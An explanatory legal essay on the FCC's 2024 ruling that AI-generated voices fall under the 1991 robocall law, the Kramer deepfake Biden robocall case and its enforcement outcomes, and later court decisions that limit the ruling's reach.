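# The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices in robocalls as a precedent for applying existing law to AI

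## The 1991 robocall law and what the FCC decided about AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the main United States law restricting automated telephone calls. It limits calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that Congress left undefined. On February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone, radio and television, released a unanimous ruling that voices generated by artificial intelligence count as "artificial" under the law. Callers who use such voices therefore generally need permission from the person they call. Eighteen days before the ruling's release, New Hampshire voters had received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to skip a primary election. Officials and advocates have since cited the ruling as proof that old statutes can apply to harms done with AI.

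The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) is a declaratory ruling, an order in which an agency explains how existing law applies without making a new rule. Its value as a precedent therefore depends on how much of the answer was already in the 1991 law.

### What the law forbids

The TCPA, codified at 47 U.S.C. § 227, contains two separate prohibitions on artificial voices. The first, § 227(b)(1)(A), covers calls to mobile phones, emergency lines, hospital rooms and any service for which the called party pays. According to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site, it is unlawful to "make any call" to those numbers using an automatic dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the call has an emergency purpose or the called party has given "prior express consent". The prohibition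 also applies to callers abroad if the recipient is in the United States.

The second prohibition, § 227(b)(1)(B), protects residential lines. It does not mention dialing systems, and its wording is slightly narrower, barring callers from using an artificial or prerecorded voice "to deliver a message" without consent. Congress let the FCC exempt some classes of calls from each prohibition, and the FCC has been far more generous with exemptions for landlines than for mobiles.

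For most calls, the statute requires only prior express consent, which may be oral. In a 2012 order, the FCC added a rule requiring written consent for advertising and telemarketing calls. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the statute does not distinguish between written and oral consent, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported. The court did not strike down the FCC's rule, according to GALA's *Fifth Circuit Limits TCPA Prior Express Written Consent Requirements*, so callers still need written consent where no court has rejected the rule.

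The table gives the main combinations for a call in an artificial voice. It follows *Delivery restrictions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the FCC's rules, as of July 2026.

| Kind of call | To a mobile phone | To a residential landline |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No consent needed | No consent needed |
| Advertising or telemarketing by a business | Written consent | Written consent |
| Non-commercial, such as a political message | Prior express consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days, if the caller honors opt-outs |
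| Commercial but without advertising | Prior express consent, with narrow exemptions for parcel notices, bank fraud alerts and the like, if free to the recipient | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days, if the caller honors opt-outs |
| By or for a tax-exempt nonprofit | Prior express consent | No consent for up to three calls in 30 days, if the caller honors opt-outs |

The row on non-commercial calls matters most for elections. A campaign may call a landline up to three times in a month with a recorded or synthetic voice without permission. Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) dates that cap to an order of December 2020, and the NCLC (2021), a consumer law group, welcomed it as the first real limit on such calls to landlines.

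Call recipients, state attorneys general and the FCC can all enforce the law. A recipient may sue for $500 per violation, or for actual monetary loss if that is greater, and a court may raise the award to as much as $1,500 if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general may sue for the same sums on behalf of their residents. The FCC can impose civil fines, called forfeitures. In his statement on the 2024 ruling, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks cited one of $5,134,000 over a 2020 robocall scheme to suppress votes. Ten thousand calls without consent could cost a caller $5 million in damages, or $15 million if the conduct was willful, and the recipients would not have to show that the message was false.

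### The inquiry came before the New Hampshire call

Before the fake Biden call, the FCC had already opened an inquiry in which it set out its reading of the 1991 law in almost the words it later adopted. That inquiry deserves more prominence than it usually gets. Accounts of the ruling tend to start with the call. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for instance, introduces the ruling as following the attempt to disrupt the New Hampshire primary, and only then mentions the inquiry.

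The FCC released *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* on November 16, 2023, after publishing a draft under the same title on October 25. It is a notice of inquiry, a request for public comment made before the agency has proposed any rule. The commissioners wrote in it that the existing prohibition on artificial voice messages "encompasses current AI technologies that generate human voices". Elsewhere they wrote more tentatively that voice cloning, the imitation of a particular person's voice, would "appear to fall within" the prohibition, and they asked for comment.

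They also raised possible objections to their own reading. In 1991 Congress had thought artificial and recorded voices a greater nuisance than live callers, but an AI system can answer questions and process a request to stop calling. They asked whether such a system might work as the "functional equivalent" of a live agent, and whether the law should treat it as one. They also asked whether a live speaker who uses software to sound like someone else would always be using an artificial voice, and about people with speech disabilities who rely on speech-generating tools.

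The first of these questions alarmed the State Attorneys General (2024), a group representing 25 states and the District of Columbia. In reply comments of January 16, 2024, the last day for comments, they warned that the FCC seemed to be opening the door to AI calls without written consent, and that just asking the question might serve as a "stamp of approval" for unscrupulous businesses. They urged the FCC to treat "any type of AI technology that generates a human voice" as an artificial voice.

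The New Hampshire call went out five days later, on January 21. The commissioners adopted the ruling on February 2 and released it on February 8, effective immediately. The call may well explain why they decided within 17 days of the close of comments, but it cannot explain their reading of the law, which had already been public for two months.

The ruling barely mentions the call. Footnote 22 cites a news report about it as one example of how voice cloning can harm people, so Cooley's *FCC* (2024) goes slightly too far in stating that the FCC does not refer to the call in the ruling at all. Starks discussed the call at more length in his separate statement.

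### How the FCC reasoned

The statute defines neither "artificial" nor "prerecorded voice", so the FCC interpreted the terms itself. It decided that cloned and other AI-generated voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them", whether or not they imitate a real person. The commissioners added that a call in which an AI system plays recorded messages is "using" a prerecorded voice, which the statute also covers.

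The FCC cited one court case in support, *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC*. Judge N. Randy Smith (2023), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that a voice is artificial when it sounds human but is "originated by artificial intelligence". This closely fits the FCC's position, but it carries less weight than it seems to. Lucine Trim had received marketing text messages, and she argued that a text has a "voice" because the word can mean any medium of expression. The court held that a voice must be audible. Trim objected that this would make the word "artificial" redundant, and Smith responded with the sentence about AI, citing a magazine article on AI voice actors. He had already written that the court "need not define" the words "artificial" or "prerecorded" to decide the case. No one in *Trim* had received an AI call, so neither side had reason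 to argue over what would count as one.

The FCC next considered soundboards, software that lets a telemarketer listen to the called person and reply by clicking on recorded clips. Two companies, NorthStar Alarm Services and Yodel Technologies, asked the FCC to declare that such calls do not use a prerecorded voice. According to the NCLC (2019), a federal court in Oklahoma had already found them liable in connection with nearly 78 million calls selling home security systems. According to the National Law Review's summary of its petition, Yodel argued that a human operator chose each clip in real time, and that the FCC's original 1992 order had implied that only wholly recorded messages were covered.

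The FCC turned both companies down on December 18, 2020, in what became known as the Soundboard Ruling. It said that a live agent's choice of clips "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a recorded voice. In 2024 the commissioners held that the same rationale covers AI, including systems that use a simulated voice "to interact with consumers". They thereby confirmed that the TCPA has no exception for technology that claims to equal a live agent, a question that had worried the attorneys general.

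The Soundboard Ruling supports that point well, but with limits. It came from a bureau of the FCC, not the commissioners, and as Mintz noted, it discussed only residential calls, although the mobile provision uses the same key words. It also concerned recorded clips of a person speaking. It therefore shows that having a human operator does not exempt a call, but leaves open whether synthetic speech is "artificial". There was still some overlap with AI, since the NCLC quoted Yodel as advertising that its software used artificial intelligence "to surface the best responses".

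The FCC recorded that no commenter opposed its conclusions. The supporters it cited were the attorneys general, the telecom trade groups USTelecom and INCOMPAS, and Transaction Network Services, which supplies services to phone carriers. Their agreement is some evidence for the FCC's reading, since USTelecom and Transaction Network Services both called it the "plain language" of the statute. But none of them was a business facing damages for AI calls, and such a defendant would look harder for a counter-argument.

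### "Illegal", unless the caller has consent

Under the ruling, robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent", as Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel put it in her statement. The FCC's news release was headed "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", which, as the legal news site JD Supra pointed out, overstates the ruling. The commissioners conceded that some AI calls may neither deceive nor annoy, but said consumers should be able to choose whether to receive them.

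Under the ruling, a business may use an AI voice if it follows the rules that have long applied to recorded messages. It needs the required level of consent or an exemption. The message must open by identifying whoever is responsible for the call, and a telemarketing message must also offer a way to opt out. The ruling does not require the business to disclose that the voice is synthetic. The FCC had asked in its inquiry about such a disclosure, digital watermarks, and holding AI developers responsible, but it adopted none of these.

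The duties also apply only to outbound calls, so they don't cover a company whose AI system answers the phone. The commissioners referred to "current" AI technologies, although the attorneys general had asked for "any type". The word "current" seems to reflect the commissioners' doubt, raised in the inquiry, about whether it was "even possible" to judge future systems yet. It is hard to see what practical difference the word makes, since a test based on whether a person is speaking the words would cover better voice generators too.

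The commissioners stressed enforcement when they described the ruling's legal effect. Rosenworcel spoke of "another tool" for going after voice cloning scams and said that state attorneys general could now pursue the callers and seek damages. Starks spoke of giving the states "certainty of authority", which is more accurate, because the states already had the power if the FCC read the statute correctly. He was less careful in saying that voice cloning in "calls and texts" falls under the TCPA. The court in *Trim*, the one case the ruling cites for its definition, had held that a silent text message has no voice.

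### Plain reading or stretch?

Cooley explained that the FCC typically cannot adopt a new rule without first publishing a proposal and taking comments on it, and that a notice of inquiry is not such a proposal. The commissioners could still clarify what the TCPA already meant, but if they went further, they used the wrong procedure.

The word "or" supports a plain reading of the law. Congress restricted artificial *or* prerecorded voices, so "artificial" ought to cover something that a recording does not, and machine-made speech is the obvious candidate. Speech synthesizers were on the market well before 1991. The prohibition does not depend on how the machine produces the sound or how convincing it is, and a better imitation is still artificial. Starks asked, "What is voice cloning, if not the use of an artificial voice?" The law's history also supports this reading. Senator Ernest Hollings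 told the Senate in 1991 that the FCC would have flexibility to consider rules for "future technologies as well as existing technologies", and in 2015 the agency applied the TCPA's ban on junk faxes to faxes that arrive as email attachments.

The dictionary definition of "voice" is weak support for the argument that the FCC stretched the law. The *Trim* court took "voice" to mean sound from the human larynx, which no AI system has. But an artificial voice need not be a voice in that strict sense, just as artificial leather need not come from a cow, and the same court accepted this.

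A better argument is that Congress had a different kind of call in mind. The machines of 1991 could not answer a question or take a request to stop, which is a large part of why lawmakers thought them worse than live callers. An AI agent that converses has much less of this fault. The text of the law also gives the argument some support, at least for landlines, where the prohibition covers an artificial voice used "to deliver a message". An open-ended conversation is not obviously the delivery of a message. The Soundboard Ruling does not fully rule out this argument, since one reason the agency gave for rejecting the petitions was that the companies had not shown that their technology performed as a live agent does. A company with a modern voice agent might try to show that its technology does.

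This objection fails for a cloned voice reading a script, as in the calls New Hampshire voters received. Such a call is one-way and no person is speaking, so the FCC applied the words as written. The FCC's reading is also the better one for conversational agents that call mobile phones, because the mobile provision does not mention delivering a message and its only test is whether the call uses an artificial voice. For conversational calls to landlines, the FCC is probably still right, but a court would have more room to disagree.

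The test works least well when a person is on the line. A scammer who uses software to make his voice sound like a relative's is still speaking the words, so under the FCC's stated reasoning his voice might not be artificial, although the deception is the same. A person who cannot speak and types sentences for a synthesizer to read aloud is not speaking them, and so might need consent before calling a friend's mobile phone. The FCC raised both problems in November 2023 but did not resolve either in the ruling that followed.

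## The New Hampshire robocall: which laws were used and what they achieved

The New Hampshire call raised neither problem because it only played a recording. Even so, the FCC punished the man behind it under a statute other than the TCPA, and only $4,500 of what a regulator and a court have ordered him to pay falls under the TCPA.

### How Steve Kramer made the call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, put the call together in three days. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) gives the fullest account, drawing on subpoenaed emails and a recorded interview with him. On Friday, January 19, 2024, he asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to make about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. On Saturday morning he emailed a script to a street magician he knew who was familiar with AI tools. The magician used software from the voice-synthesis company ElevenLabs to imitate Biden's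 voice. He sent back two versions little more than an hour after getting the script, and Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

The message told Democrats that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans, and that they should "save" their vote for November. In fact, voters could take part in both elections. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase.

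He also wanted the caller ID to show a New Hampshire number, since people there would be more likely to answer. He searched federal campaign finance filings and chose the number of the treasurer of a committee urging Democrats to write in Biden, whose name was not on the ballot. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic Party official. Her phone account was in her spouse's name, so recipients saw that name. Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence, in a different voice, telling people to press two or call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

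Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 p.m. on January 21. By 7:12 p.m. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 of them using equipment from Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life routed calls through Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put them onto the public phone network. Sullivan heard from the first puzzled recipient at about 6:17. She received ten more calls by eight o'clock, and left a restaurant to try to correct the message.

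An industry group traced the robocalls in time for the FCC to send Lingo a cease-and-desist letter on February 6, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later, saying he had wanted to warn people about AI. According to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), Kramer had previously worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The Phillips campaign denied any involvement.

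Four legal proceedings followed.

| Proceeding | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act | $6 million fine, which he refuses to pay |
| FCC against Lingo | Caller ID authentication rules | $1 million settlement and a compliance plan |
| New Hampshire against Kramer | State crimes of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate | Acquittal on all counts |
| League of Women Voters and three voters against Kramer and the three companies | Voting Rights Act, TCPA and two state laws on political calls | Settlements with the companies; $22,500 default judgment and an injunction against Kramer |

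### The FCC fined Kramer for the number, not the voice

The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 makes it illegal to knowingly send misleading caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. It is in the same section of the US Code as the TCPA, but a violation does not depend on the kind of voice or the called person's consent. Kramer could have broken this law by reading the script himself with a false caller ID, but he would not have broken it by playing the fake Biden voice from his own number.

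The FCC had little trouble proving its case, since Kramer had told investigators that he chose Sullivan's number deliberately. To show intent to defraud, the commissioners applied the usual elements of fraud except reliance, so they did not have to find a voter who had stayed home because of the call. They found intent to cause harm in Kramer's attempt to talk people out of voting and in the many callbacks he had directed to Sullivan. Kramer never gave a substantive answer to the charges.

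To set the fine, FCC staff checked 3,000 of the 9,581 calls and confirmed that each carried Sullivan's number. The commissioners started from $1,000 per call, as they had in earlier mass-spoofing cases, and doubled it because of the gravity of Kramer's conduct, which brought the fine for the 3,000 calls to $6 million. At the same rate, the fine for all 9,581 calls would have been about $19.2 million. The legal maximum was $14,067 per call.

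The commissioners cited misuse of AI as one reason for a higher fine. They mentioned their February ruling only in the legal background, where they added that using a cloned voice with a false number "may further demonstrate" bad intent.

The case against Lingo also concerned the phone number displayed to recipients. Under the STIR/SHAKEN system, carriers vouch for a caller's right to use the displayed number. The FCC found that Lingo had given the calls the highest level of assurance without verifying that Life had any connection with Sullivan's number. It proposed a $2 million penalty in May 2024 and settled for $1 million in August. CyberScoop reported that Lingo must also hire a senior manager who knows STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC charged neither Kramer nor Lingo under the TCPA.

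### A jury acquitted Kramer of the state crimes

New Hampshire's attorney general charged Steven Kramer under state election law. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) announced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, with one count of each type for each of 13 voters in four counties. Each felony carried up to seven years in prison. Eleven counts of each type went to trial in Belknap County in June 2025.

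The suppression law makes it a crime to knowingly try to deter someone from voting by using "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds". The impersonation law applies to anyone who "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate" in a call they place.

Kramer admitted orchestrating the call but disputed whether these laws covered it. He argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the primary calendar. Prosecutors tried to keep this argument from the jury. According to the Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025), Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because his understanding of the party's actions was relevant to his intent. She agreed to tell jurors that the state had lawfully held a primary, but they did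 not have to accept this. On the impersonation counts, the defense argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary.

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts on June 13. Ramer (2025) wrote in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense, though juries do not give reasons for their verdicts.

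None of these defense arguments depended on the technology, and a man who had hired a human impressionist could have made them all, so the acquittal does not prove that old laws cannot apply to voice cloning. The arguments were available because the state had to prove facts about the election, the candidate and Kramer's intent. A TCPA plaintiff has to prove only that a call used a restricted kind of voice without the consent or exemption it needed. The words "himself or herself" also fit awkwardly when someone commissions a recording of another man's voice. Prosecutors tried to overcome that problem by alleging that Kramer was legally accountable for what others had done.

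### The civil suit tested the TCPA, but only in part

The plaintiffs in *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, a federal suit filed in March 2024, did use the TCPA. They were the League, which is a voting rights group, its national organization, and three voters who had received the call on their home landlines. All three voters had recognized the call as a fake and voted anyway. The plaintiffs also relied on the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters and on two New Hampshire laws, which require recorded political messages to identify their sponsors and forbid callers to misrepresent where a campaign call comes from.

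Life and Voice Broadcasting asked the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not "initiate" the calls, the word used in the TCPA's landline provision. Judge Steven McAuliffe refused on March 26, 2025 (*Order*, 2025). The statute doesn't define the word, so he turned to two older FCC rulings. In 2013 the agency decided that a company initiates a call when it takes the steps needed to place it physically, and that sellers can also be liable for calls their agents make. In 2015 it added those who are "so involved" in placing a particular call that they should count as having initiated it. Relevant facts include whether a calling platform knowingly lets a client use it for unlawful purposes.

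McAuliffe assumed, without deciding, that neither company had physically initiated the calls. He still found the claim plausible, mainly because Voice Broadcasting had suggested the opt-out sentence, which implied that it knew what the message said. This approach lets plaintiffs pursue the businesses that distribute a fake as well as the person who ordered it. But at that stage McAuliffe had to take the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, and the companies settled before the plaintiffs had to prove them.

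The companies also argued that political calls to landlines are exempt from the consent requirement. McAuliffe wrote that he "need not decide" whether the fake Biden message qualified, because even exempt calls must offer an automated way to opt out, plus a toll-free number if they go to voicemail, and directing people to Sullivan's private phone plainly did not comply. He did not discuss the instruction to press two, but his conclusion is probably right even if that option worked, because the message gave no toll-free number for people who heard it on voicemail. A future caller who identified himself and set up a proper opt-out could still claim the exemption for a political deepfake.

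### Settlements and a default judgment

The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Lingo on the day of McAuliffe's opinion, in the League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025). Free Speech For People, the legal group that represented the plaintiffs, says the terms are confidential.

Life and Voice Broadcasting settled publicly that May. In the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". They agreed to obtain a signed attestation for every caller ID and to have an employee listen to each recording before a campaign goes out. They must also drop clients who spoof numbers or intimidate voters, and report them to the authorities. The judgment requires no payment and binds only these two companies, but it may do more than either FCC penalty to prevent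 a similar call, because an employee would have to hear the recording before it reached voters.

Kramer, the remaining defendant, never appeared in court. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc recommended judgment against him on all four claims. Nobody objected, and the district judge approved the recommendation on November 21 in the court's *Order* (2025).

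Each voter could claim $500 under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of the two state laws, or $2,500 in all. Relying on the FCC's findings as evidence, Saint-Marc found that Kramer had acted willfully and knowingly and tripled the amount to $7,500. The total for the three voters is $22,500, a fifth of it under the TCPA.

The injunction addresses deepfakes more directly. Saint-Marc listed what Kramer may not do anywhere in the United States, rather than simply ordering him to obey the statutes, because courts often consider such orders too vague. Among other things, Kramer may not use an automatic dialing system to make election calls with a recording "convincingly altered or manipulated" to misrepresent what someone said, unless that person has consented. The TCPA requires consent only from the person called, not from the person imitated.

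Caren Short, the League of Women Voters' legal director, called the ruling a "critical precedent" in a League statement. That description is generous because Kramer defaulted, which means he conceded the facts alleged against him and no one argued the law on his side. Saint-Marc dealt with his liability under the TCPA in one paragraph, holding him responsible for his agents, and did not discuss the landline exemption. She also assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act they had invoked, which courts disagree on. Kramer did not oppose the FCC's case against him either, but he contested the criminal charges and won.

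### Kramer has refused to pay

Kramer told the Associated Press after his acquittal that he would not pay the FCC. He then also refused to pay the voters. Insurance Journal quoted an email in which he said he had never responded to the lawsuit "because I was already acquitted on 22 counts". A lawyer for the plaintiffs said they would explore further action if he did not pay.

The FCC cannot seize the $6 million itself. It must refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which may then sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026). No collection suit against Kramer or payment by him appears to have become public. In her September 2024 statement on Kramer's fine, however, Rosenworcel described the carrier Lingo as "ultimately paying" its $1 million.

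### The AI ruling added very little here

The message was a recording, so it used a "prerecorded voice" regardless of how "artificial" is defined. The FCC described the calls as "prerecorded voice robocalls" when it fined Kramer. The TCPA would have applied equally if an actor had recorded the script. McAuliffe mentioned the AI ruling only in a footnote that quoted an FCC consumer guide, and Saint-Marc did not mention it.

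The FCC had already used the TCPA against recorded calls meant to suppress voting. In 2023, before its ruling on AI voices, it imposed the $5.1 million fine that Starks cited in his statement on that ruling. The fine was against Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two political operatives who in 2020 had sent recorded messages to mobile phones without consent, to frighten people out of voting by mail. The FCC could presumably have brought the same charge against Kramer for any of his calls that reached mobile phones. The commissioners did not explain why they relied on the spoofing law alone, but that law had the clear advantage of covering calls to both landlines and mobiles and leaving no room for a dispute over consent or exemptions.

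Rosenworcel had presented the AI ruling as a tool for state attorneys general, but New Hampshire's attorney general prosecuted Kramer under state election law instead. A TCPA suit over all 9,581 calls could have sought about $14.4 million at the top rate of $1,500 per call, less the amount for any calls covered by the landline exemption.

The ruling would have mattered much more if Kramer had used a system that talked with voters in Biden's voice and composed its answers during the call. The voice would not have been prerecorded, so a TCPA case over it would have depended on whether it counted as "artificial".

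## How courts and the FCC can narrow the ruling

Since June 2025, trial judges have been free to disagree with the FCC's reading of the TCPA. When the agency issued its ruling in February 2024, trial courts in much of the country had to accept that reading. The FCC can also undo much of the ruling's effect without withdrawing it, by exempting calls from the consent requirement.

### Trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC

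Trial courts' old obligation to follow FCC orders came from the Hobbs Act, a 1950 law that gives anyone aggrieved by an order 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. According to NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power*, seven federal appeals courts had held that trial courts could not question such an order. The deadline to challenge the AI ruling passed in April 2024. In those circuits, a company that began using AI voices a year later would have been bound by the FCC's definition.

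The Supreme Court ended this in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025). A chiropractic practice had sued the healthcare company McKesson over advertising faxes, on behalf of everyone who had received them. During the case, the FCC declared that an online fax service is not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the TCPA. The trial court treated that order as binding and dissolved the group claim, which left the practice with $6,000 in damages for 12 faxes. The justices held, six to three, that trial courts must interpret the statute themselves while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view. The holding applies to both government and private suits.

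The FCC's fax order, like its AI ruling, was a declaratory ruling on whether the 1991 law covers a newer technology. In *McLaughlin*, the plaintiff wanted a broader reading of the law than the FCC's order allowed. Callers, rather than plaintiffs, would want to attack the AI ruling.

A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that made courts accept an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now find the best reading. An agency's view can still persuade them, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law, has held it consistently and drew on its own expertise. The AI ruling is consistent with the FCC's 2020 decision on soundboards, but it came some 32 years after the statute, and whether a voice is "artificial" depends more on the meaning of an English word than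 on the FCC's knowledge of telephone networks.

The ruling's conclusion probably doesn't need the FCC's authority, though. In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided in January 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a text message is a "call" under the TCPA. According to Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are "Calls" Under the TCPA* (2026), the court relied on the statute's plain language, not on deference to the FCC. A judge could treat AI voices the same way, because the best arguments for the FCC's reading, such as the everyday meaning of "artificial", are based on the statute itself.

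The best counterargument concerns conversational systems. The FCC relied on its Soundboard Ruling when it rejected the idea that such a system might count as a live agent, but neither ruling now binds a trial court. A company could therefore argue that Congress meant to cover only the unresponsive machines of 1991 and, for landlines, that a conversation does not "deliver a message".

For mobile phones, the wording of the statute is a serious obstacle to this argument. Congress's purpose also helps the company less than it might seem. *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback* (Backman and Taub, 2026) says the Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Howard* that Congress wanted to prevent the nuisance of answering a call and immediately hearing a robot's voice. A conversational agent still brings people to the phone to talk to a machine. No court appears to have decided a contested case in 2025 or 2026 on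 whether an AI-generated voice is "artificial", so neither side's argument has been properly tested.

### What an FCC fine is worth

Courts also make the final decision if the FCC fines someone over an AI voice. The agency fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for mishandling customers' location data, and both companies argued that it had violated their right to a jury trial. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, but another rejected Verizon's claim. The Supreme Court ruled for the FCC in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) on June 4, by eight votes to one.

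The FCC kept its power to issue fines because, in the Court's view, the fines do not oblige anyone to pay. If the recipient refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the case from the beginning. Until the government wins, the recipient owes no interest, and the FCC may not use the unpaid fine against the recipient in other proceedings. Kramer can therefore ignore his $6 million fine for the New Hampshire call unless the Justice Department sues him by about September 2029.

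The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) says that companies may now be more willing to refuse to pay and wait for a trial, and that the Justice Department might decline some cases because of its own priorities. If the department did sue over an AI voice, *McLaughlin* would apply there too, so the government would have to persuade a judge that the voice was "artificial" and could cite the 2024 ruling only as an argument.

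### When the AI voice joins after the call has begun

The Ninth Circuit's other holding in *Howard* limits the ruling more directly. During the 2020 election campaign, the Republican National Committee sent the plaintiff a text with a video file, which the phone downloaded automatically. The TCPA bars callers from using an artificial or prerecorded voice to "make" a call to a mobile phone or "initiate" one to a landline. The majority read both verbs as referring to how a call begins. Because the text arrived without any voice and the recipient had to press play to hear one, the majority held that the committee had not violated this part of the law.

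Judge Rawlinson dissented on this point. As Troutman reported, she considered the text and video a single call that used a recorded voice, and saw nothing in the statute requiring the voice to come first. The majority replied that her reading could outlaw recorded messages for people on hold, and even hold music with vocals.

A federal trial court in Illinois had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *Moore v. Farmers Group*. The plaintiff had spoken to a live telemarketer, who then tried to transfer the call. A recording announced that the number was on the Do Not Call list and should not be transferred. According to Burr's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call*, the court defined "making a call" as "dialing, placing, or initiating" it, and dismissed the claim because no recorded voice had done so.

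Both cases were about recordings, but "artificial" and "prerecorded" belong to the same phrase and depend on the same verbs. In the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, a business could apparently have an employee spend a few seconds saying hello and then hand the call to an AI agent, without the consent that an AI voice normally requires. It would still need consent to call mobile phones with an automatic dialing system. A political operative could do the same by having a volunteer announce a message from the president before a clone of the president's voice starts talking.

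This maneuver can still be challenged. The *Howard* majority's example was a live caller who asks whether the other person is willing to hear a recording. Its holding, as worded, does not require that agreement, but a later court might treat a caller who switches to a cloned voice without warning differently. The *Moore* court also considered whether the attempted transfer had created a second call within the first, and found that the facts did not show one made with a recorded voice. A plaintiff transferred to an AI agent could argue that the transfer was a new call and that the AI voice began it. The court also considered it important that the recording in *Moore* had stopped a telemarketing attempt, which an AI sales agent would not do. *Howard* binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit, and *Moore* binds no other court.

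Neither decision helps the sender of an ordinary AI robocall, in which the synthetic voice speaks first. Both decisions are also consistent with the Soundboard Ruling, because there the FCC addressed calls that opened with a recorded clip.

### The stricter rules the FCC proposed

On August 7, 2024, six months after its ruling, the FCC adopted a proposal for rules specific to AI. It defined an "AI-generated call" as an outbound call or text whose voice or words come from machine learning or similar computational tools. When asking for consent, callers would have to disclose that the consent may cover AI-generated calls. Callers using an AI-generated voice would also have to say so at the start of each call.

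The proposal also addressed whether people who speak through a synthesizer need consent for their calls, which the February ruling had left open. It would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use any technology of this kind, as long as the calls contain no advertising.

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) called the proposal "overly broad" and warned of significant costs for campaigns. It had a point about breadth, since the definition included "predictive algorithms" as well as large language models. The FCC itself had asked whether the definition covered too much, and whether it needed one at all now that it had classed AI voices as artificial.

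The comment period ended in October 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Callers therefore still have no general duty under the TCPA to disclose that a voice is synthetic, and people who rely on speech synthesizers still lack the proposed exemption. A final rule might have carried more weight in court than the declaratory ruling. NCLC pointed out that the Supreme Court had earlier suggested treating rules adopted after public comment differently from interpretations, although the justices drew no such distinction in *McLaughlin*.

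### The petition to free political AI calls from consent

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group active in that year's congressional elections, asked the FCC to let political callers use an artificial or prerecorded voice, "including an AI-generated voice", in calls to mobile phones without prior consent. Four days later, the agency invited comments in *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026).

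The group requested both a waiver of the FCC's consent rule and an exemption from the matching provision of the TCPA. The exemption matters more because the FCC can waive its own rules but needs authorization from Congress to set aside a statute. Section 227(b)(2)(C) authorizes it to exempt calls to mobile phones if the recipient is not charged, on whatever conditions it considers necessary to protect privacy.

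According to Rouzer's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (NCLC, 2026), Club for Growth proposed two conditions. Callers could make no more than three calls in 30 days, and they would have to stop within 10 days of a request. The three-call cap matches the existing cap on non-commercial calls to landlines.

According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group argued that the change would help political organizations reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, said that the FCC should treat political speech as it already treats mobile calls about parcels, bank accounts and medical appointments. The comparison is weak, at least for banks. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), an FCC draft order from September 2026,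 describes the bank exemption as covering four narrow purposes, such as fraud warnings, and only numbers that customers had provided. The draft would let banks use numbers from other reliable sources, but they would still be calling their own customers, while a political group would mostly be calling strangers.

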